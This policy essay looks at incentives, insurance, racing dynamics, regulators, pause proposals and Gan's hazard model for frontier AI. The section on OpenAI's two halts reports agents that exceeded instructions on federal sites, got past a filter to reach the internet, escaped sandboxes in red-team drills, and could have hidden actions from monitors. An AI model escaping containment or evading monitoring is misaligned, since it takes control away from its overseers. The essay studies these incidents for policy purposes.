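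The insurance available is tiny compared with the potential liabilities, though. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

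Insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and frontier AI has almost no such record. They also need losses to be mostly independent, so that premiums from the many clients without losses pay for the few who have them, but one faulty model can fail for thousands of clients at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

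Catastrophe bonds might reach further. Investors put up money and receive a yearly payment, but lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers proposes that developers fund the payments, with riskier developers paying more. If five developers each paid $10 million a year and investors wanted a return of 10 to 14 percent, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), so the bonds would cover at most half a percent. The company sells AI insurance and so benefits from such warnings, but even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the bonds would cover at most a twentieth of the damage.

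The same report found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI sits in ordinary policies whose premiums do not account for it. Careless and careful clients then pay the same premium, so this insurance can weaken restraint. Insurers have started to remove this cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that by April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that the exclusions will spread to policies that protect directors and professionals.

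CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a hospital or an accounting firm that wants to use AI. But the large developers have carried on without adequate cover, so when insurers withdraw, developers are affected mainly because their customers buy less.

### How racing weakens caution

Competition raises the cost of a safeguard, because the time it takes may let a rival get ahead. In the example above, a company worth $2 trillion gained a net $1 billion by buying the safeguard. A resulting delay that lowered the company's value by 0.05 percent would cancel that gain.

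*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

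Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety slightly below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

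s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's level of precautions, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between the teams, e. If s is higher than Δ/e, the rival has a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. The leader therefore settles at s = Δ/e, or at complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90 percent chance. Halving the enmity when the lead is 0.1 lowers the chance to 80 percent. The second team creates this risk by being close behind, even though it never overtakes in this model.

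More competitors raise the risk of disaster, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer in capability. When e = 1 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50 and 80 percent. This suggests that disclosing more about companies' progress could increase the risk, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

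These percentages follow from the scales chosen for the model and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also treats every precaution as a disadvantage, whereas some safety work makes an AI system more useful to paying customers. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Anthropic's statements are mixed evidence of whether it would restrain itself. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that it will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. However, Hindustan Times reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure. The promise is the stronger commitment of the two, but it is easier to keep for a company with a comfortable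 lead than for one with a rival close behind.

### Existing regulators in 2026

Governments can also restrain AI companies with powers they already have. Three cases from 2026 show how far those powers reach.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In October, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, and the agency later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The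 investigation gives companies a reason to keep good records and avoid exaggerating how safe their products are. The rule against deception constrains a company less if it openly tells investors that its technology might threaten humanity.

The government intervened much more forcefully in the second case. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that proposed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The order created no licensing system and cited no law that would permit one, according to an analysis in Just Security. But on 12 June the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). It did this by using export controls to ban foreigners from using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. The Commerce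 Department lifted the restrictions in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

By then the administration had also pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process the long-term default. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes these moves as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Critics with different politics drew similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had set up involuntary preapproval in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

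The motive for the June action is also in doubt. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action continued this dispute and had little to do with safety. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a different process.

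The June interventions also restricted only customers' access to models, which did not make OpenAI's internal tests safer. Within weeks of the limits on GPT-5.6, a model from that series, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face attack from inside those tests.

The European Union has a law written for AI, the AI Act, but it too fits internal testing poorly because it exempts research. A European Commission official said that the Act's rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On this reading, a dangerous test can break the rules only if containment fails. The Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, but had so far sent only requests for information, according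 to Bloomberg. The prospect of a fine may still encourage better containment, but the maximum is 3 percent of annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion, or a thousandth of its market value.

In 2026, officials acted after incidents or during disputes, mostly with laws written for other purposes. Livermore's account of how US agencies choose their work helps to explain this, since it finds that they respond mainly to political overseers, lawsuits, interest groups and sudden emergencies. Officials therefore found it hard to keep doing nothing, and their interventions were difficult to predict. Unpredictable interventions are a weaker deterrent because a company has less reason to pay for a safeguard that will not protect it from the next sudden order.

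### The case for restraint

Even if existing incentives are weak, a new rule might not do better, because people also adapt to new dangers without one. In April 2026, an AI coding agent at PocketOS Software used an access token with too many permissions to delete the firm's working databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The founder described the accident publicly, so other firms could narrow their own agents' permissions and keep backups where no agent can reach them.

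This kind of adaptation reduces the damage when a model fails, whoever built it, but does little to change what AI developers decide. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider such resilience very important but neglected, so they evidently do not expect enough of it to develop on its own. Resilience also depends on learning from failures, which is possible only if enough of society survives them.

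A second argument for restraint is that the benefits of AI arrive sooner if nobody delays them. A third is that early rules may aim at the wrong risk. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) cite a 1992 US law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. Their AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. Rules are also hard to remove. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air.

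Experts have shared some of this scepticism. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US specialists to judge 11 kinds of measure. The panel rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising, and preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But the panel answered in early 2025, well before the incidents of 2026.

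Because rules are hard to undo, a government can benefit from waiting to learn more before it commits itself, a benefit economists call option value. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a risk is real and will cause $1 trillion of harm unless the government adopts a rule that costs $100 billion. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000 billion − $100 billion, or $150 billion. If the government will know in a year whether the risk is real, it can wait and pay for the rule only if needed, which raises the expected value to 0.25 × ($1,000 billion − $100 billion), or $225 billion.

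Winter and Bullock agree that waiting has value but want governments to use the time to prepare. Under their proposal, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy rules for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. They would require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, expand government testing and hire far more experts. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be small. They write that an abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. The burden on taxpayers could be large, because the proposal calls for almost unlimited government spending on preparation.

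Like Barnett and Scher, they expect governments to step in eventually, and object to leaving everything to the market because an unprepared government would intervene badly. They published this argument in April, less than eight weeks before the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. The June order weakens the objection that a government with more capacity to regulate will use it too eagerly, since the administration intervened drastically without having built that capacity first.

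In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They still want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. They also want work to begin on technology for checking what AI chips are doing, a field that employs barely 50 people by some optimistic estimates.

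The strongest argument against waiting is that irreversible harm might come first. In the example, let q be the chance that a real risk causes its harm before the government adopts the rule. The value of waiting falls from $225 billion to $225 billion × (1 − q), so acting now, which is worth $150 billion, is better if q exceeds one third. If a real risk has a 1 percent chance of causing its harm each month, q is about 11 percent over a year and waiting is still better. At 5 percent a month, q is about 46 percent and acting now is better.

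Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, because research would continue in authoritarian states, and that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both points lower the value of acting now. But they also warn that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Waiting without preparing raises q. The government may also learn less from waiting than the example assumes, since a year without incident is weak evidence of safety.

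## What a pause would stop, and the pauses tried so far

A government that thinks waiting is too dangerous can try to stop development, and in 2026 two companies briefly stopped parts of it themselves. Proposals for a pause or slowdown differ in what they stop, whom they bind, how long they last, and what ends them.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to write shared safety rules during the pause. No leading company announced a pause in response. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later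 ones. He thinks today's models are far more useful to study. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a milder measure, limiting the growth of frontier capability to an agreed rate per year.

The institute published a second appeal, with no time limit, in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement with a similar aim. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The research restriction matters because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of compute.

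In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to stop AI development, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. A bill from the following month would ban superintelligence outright.

The AI Futures Project proposes a long slowdown instead. Its "Plan A", published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan depends on an international agreement that would make all AI research public.

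That same summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, so the letter would not slow anything by itself. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI might one day speed up frontier model development so much that the world would need to pace it.

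Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that he did not mean stopping, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals 'two ways AI progress could go very badly'*.

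Both companies became more specific on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier companies with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors), and rules for pacing the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt.

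OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first one, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the model.

| Proposal | What it stops or slows | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it |
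|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Passage of time |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Countries in the coalition | Open-ended | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
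| September 2026 bill | Superintelligence | Developers under US law | Permanent | Only repeal |
| Plan A | Progress towards superintelligence | Countries in the agreement | Until 2040 | Readiness for superintelligence |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | US frontier companies | 60 to 90 days per model | Passage of time, unless an agency extends it |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Progress past a set capability level | All frontier developers | Open-ended | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

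If a pause ends on a set date, anyone can check whether the date has passed, but the safety work may not be done by then. Ending the pause only when a condition is met avoids that problem, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. Scientists might take decades to reach a consensus, whereas a company assessing its own safeguards could declare them sufficient within days.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China does not join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that bound everyone.

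The AI Futures Project disagrees with him more fundamentally. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed set on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

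### Four ways for the United States to slow its own companies

The AI Futures Project also describes four instruments the US government could use to impose requirements without a treaty. Inspectors would need to observe something different for each one.

The simplest pause is a full stop on capability gains. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. An inspector would have to confirm that every working chip is running an existing model for a customer. Companies could still make some progress, because they could generate training data for later use and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The Project regards this as a stopgap until rules that allow some training are ready.

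Under the second instrument, companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. A company that had been spending half of its compute on capability research would therefore keep the equivalent of 10 percent, a fifth of its earlier effort.

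To enforce the 70 percent share, inspectors would have to check where training data came from as well as count chips. Otherwise, a company could pay another firm to generate training data with the company's own models, record the work as customer use and then take the data back. The Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. It thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

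The 25 percent share is hard to police because many projects are both safety research and capability research. The Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. Inspectors would mostly check that companies had published the work, but would need to see the full records to judge requests for secrecy. Companies might keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to frontier models. The Project suggests starting with about 5 percent and raising the share if the arrangement works.

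The third instrument would let a company use a model for AI research only after a set delay, say nine months from the end of training. A model completed in January could not help build its successors until October, though customers could use it in the meantime. The public would see a new model before it started speeding up research, and a badly misaligned model would have less opportunity to sabotage its successor.

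This rule has the most effect when progress is fast. If models change little in nine months, a company loses little by using an older one, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. Inspectors would need to see what models are doing inside the company and decide whether it counts as AI research. A programmer fixing a data pipeline with a model's help might be supporting a public product, a safety experiment or the next training run.

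Amodei's waiting period is a shorter version of the same rule. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Covering every improvement is also a generous assumption, since Amodei would apply the wait only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

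The last instrument is a cap on assessed risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The Project's example figure of 1 percent a month is based on the assumptions that regulation cuts the total risk from 75 to about 40 percent and that three companies share the rest. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.51, and dividing that by three companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent a month, close to the Project's figure. If the slowdown stretched the 18 months to three years, each company's average monthly risk would have to be half as high to keep the total at 40 percent.

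An inspector would have to judge the risk by looking at the company's plans, security and monitoring, and at how its models behave. The Project admits that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule is harder to abuse because it applies the same percentages to everyone.

Unlike a fixed share of compute, a risk cap rewards a company for anything that makes its work safer, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a less efficient design that people can understand. A fixed share also gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The Project wants that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research.

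The AI Futures Project at first thought a risk cap would be the ideal system if governments had time to prepare, but by December it had concluded that this was the wrong approach for now. Lifland instead favours caps on the compute used for AI research. Amodei prefers to let an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He has not proposed values for the thresholds. Someone would also have to decide how much safety is enough, which the Project does not think anyone can yet do reliably.

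### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. The first slowdown followed the attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many jobs in which models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

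OpenAI spoke of significant costs and delays to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, so outsiders could not check even the dates.

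The second halt began after an agent got onto the internet on 20 September. It was training on a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried other search engines, found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. In its safety case, the written argument that a training run is safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not do this.

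OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The pause did not cover weaker models, or use of the most capable ones without tools. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

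Some reports linked the halt to a different problem. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) noted that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. But OpenAI's report attributes the halt to the escape on 20 September.

During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no easy route to the internet that an agent could use while hiding from its monitors. The halt was therefore somewhat useful, but the result also suggests that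 the earlier slowdown, which OpenAI had used partly to secure the same kind of environment, had left serious gaps.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, about three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the halt came "at a real competitive cost" but has given no figure.

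The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of an earlier review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review is useful evidence about OpenAI's controls, but it did not establish what the company stopped in September or for how long.

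### Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay. It will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if the safety work is not good enough by then. The company wants to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve alignment.

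Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. Amodei argues that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He says the delay loses ground to rivals but gives no dollar figure.

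The company is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. The period starts when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but it can use the model for security and safety research once it has judged internal use safe. Both measures are experiments, and Anthropic has not committed to keeping them.

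Lifland's estimates suggest that the 14-day wait, though less conspicuous, matters more than the six-week postponement of pretraining. The postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime and the January run can begin with better methods. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

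In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) reaches a higher figure with a simpler calculation. He assumes that six more generations of models remain before people lose the ability to stop AI, and that each 14-day wait halts all progress, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He chose both assumptions to favour Anthropic and still finds the result hopelessly inadequate. He objects that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt the longer wait alone, and argues that a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

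### Criticism of company pauses

A harsher criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it has delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety rather than capability research. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

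There is some evidence that the delay is real. According to the blog, Anthropic had already told investors in an October share prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even the blog's author believes that the company postponed something. The filing is better evidence that a delay happened than of exactly how long it lasted, and it is not evidence about the 14-day rule, which Anthropic announced later. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with the rule from inside the company, but Anthropic has not said that anyone will, and Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have had less access than an employee would have.

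Tech Trenches also argues that the delay suits Anthropic. The company released new models in September and November as usual, and it delayed a training run that customers could not see. Its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because a major index was adding the shares that day and funds that track it had to buy them. The blog describes it as suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep coinciding with product launches and fundraising. But Anthropic had two major releases and a share sale between late September and late November, so almost any date in those months would have been close to one of them.

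The argument about regulation is stronger. Government tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period would burden a smaller company trying to reach the frontier more than an established one. Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill, which surfaced in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That power to stop development is much narrower than the one Amodei publicly proposed six weeks later. He may have changed his mind, but the company has not published a bill containing the waiting period.

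A measure that helps a company can still reduce risk. Better protection of model weights guards Anthropic's most valuable property and also makes it harder for a criminal or hostile state to obtain a dangerous model. But a rival cannot safely match a pause that only the pausing company can observe. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It has begun to publish its models' perplexity over time, which would let a rival see its progress slow if OpenAI reports the figures honestly and includes its unreleased models.

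## How delay lowers or raises the risk

Even a pause that everyone could verify would lower the risk only if people used the time well. Existing AI systems would stay dangerous during it, and development may speed up afterwards. Gan's economic model separates these effects.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

State hazard is the danger that exists while a system of a given capability exists. It grows with time, because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the developer gains, not on how long that takes. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

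Safety research can lower both kinds of hazard. Gan treats its results as a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model as well as the current one. The hazard in any month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard at that capability, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained per month. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

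Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month, development adds another 1 percent, and S is zero. A pause reduces the speed of development to zero, so the hazard drops at once from 2 percent to 1 percent. If safety research during the pause adds 0.69 to S, which halves the hazard, it falls to 0.5 percent by the end of the pause and returns to only 1 percent when development resumes. If researchers learn nothing, the hazard stays at 1 percent during the pause and returns to 2 percent afterwards. In that case, the company takes the same steps later, and the pause has added months of state hazard.

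Slowing down has a similar effect. At half speed, the monthly step hazard halves but the number of months doubles, so the total step hazard stays the same. The total state hazard doubles unless researchers use the extra time to learn something.

Whether waiting another month is worthwhile depends on how much hazard lies ahead, what fraction of it a month of research removes, and how dangerous the current model is. At the start of Gan's scenario, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386. A month of research removes about 8.6% of that, or 0.119, while waiting adds only 0.002. Near the end, the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains for research to reduce, so waiting another month does more harm than good.

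Dangers unrelated to AI also continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower AI risk by about 1 percent and raise the risk from natural disasters by 0.0001 percent. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percent a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarises a 2023 debate about pausing, estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a world without AI ends in extinction or severe decline within 100 years. Spread evenly, 50 percent is about 0.7 percent a year, which is close to the estimated 1 percent reduction in AI risk from a year's delay. But the 50 percent figure includes declines from which people could recover, and the post also says short, well-designed pauses could improve the odds a lot.

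### What a year of delay achieves in Gan's scenario

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation cuts the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, when the company's compute stays fixed and it keeps using 5 percent of that compute for safety research. This gives a 40 percent risk if each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months leave 36 percent of that hazard, so the cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

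The benefit of an early pause is therefore partly an assumption of the model. The other inputs are also judgments or illustrative values: compute doubles every six months, state and step hazard are equal at full speed, and the danger ends once AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. From these inputs, the model calculates how the result changes with the use of the freed compute and the productivity of safety research, where a productivity of 1 means the 8.3 percent rate.

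| Course of action | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 1 | About 63% |
| 12-month pause, capability research compute moves to safety | 1 | 15% |
| 12 months of safety research with all compute, then development at the original pace | 1 | 2% |
| The same | 0.69 | 8% |
| 12-month pause at the start, researchers learn nothing | 0 | About 70% |

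An ordinary pause leaves about four times as much risk when all compute serves customers as when the compute for capability research moves to safety. The company learns at half its usual rate in the first case, mostly by studying models it has already deployed, and at about twice its usual rate in the second.

The policy that leaves 2 or 8 percent is more drastic. For a year, the company uses all its compute for safety research and serves no customers. It then develops AI at the pace it would have kept at full speed, but a year later. Because its compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

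Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because the services grow so quickly that the first two years account for only about 7 percent of that value. The delay may still matter to customers who need the service now. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value implies, the version that meets Gan's conditions with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of initial research. Customers then lose 4.1 percent of the value, but the remaining risk is 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

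The two conditions are that the combined hazard from all companies never exceeds about 4.9 percent a month and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a rival would need to catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks the US cannot pause at all because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

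The two conditions together determine how productive safety research has to be. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the limit, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research, so the halvings take about 17.2 months in total. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the permitted delay adds 12, for a total of 30 months. No policy can meet both conditions if productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value. The policy in the table needs 0.69 of the fitted value, partly because some compute has to go to development.

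The 8 percent therefore applies at the lowest safety research productivity for which the policy works. It is not quite comparable with the 75 percent, because full speed is also more dangerous when safety research is less productive. At half the fitted productivity, full speed would carry a 94 percent risk.

The low figures also depend on early lessons remaining useful for much stronger models, which is hard to test before those models exist. If half of the knowledge becomes useless during development, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, slightly above the fitted value.

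### When researchers learn nothing

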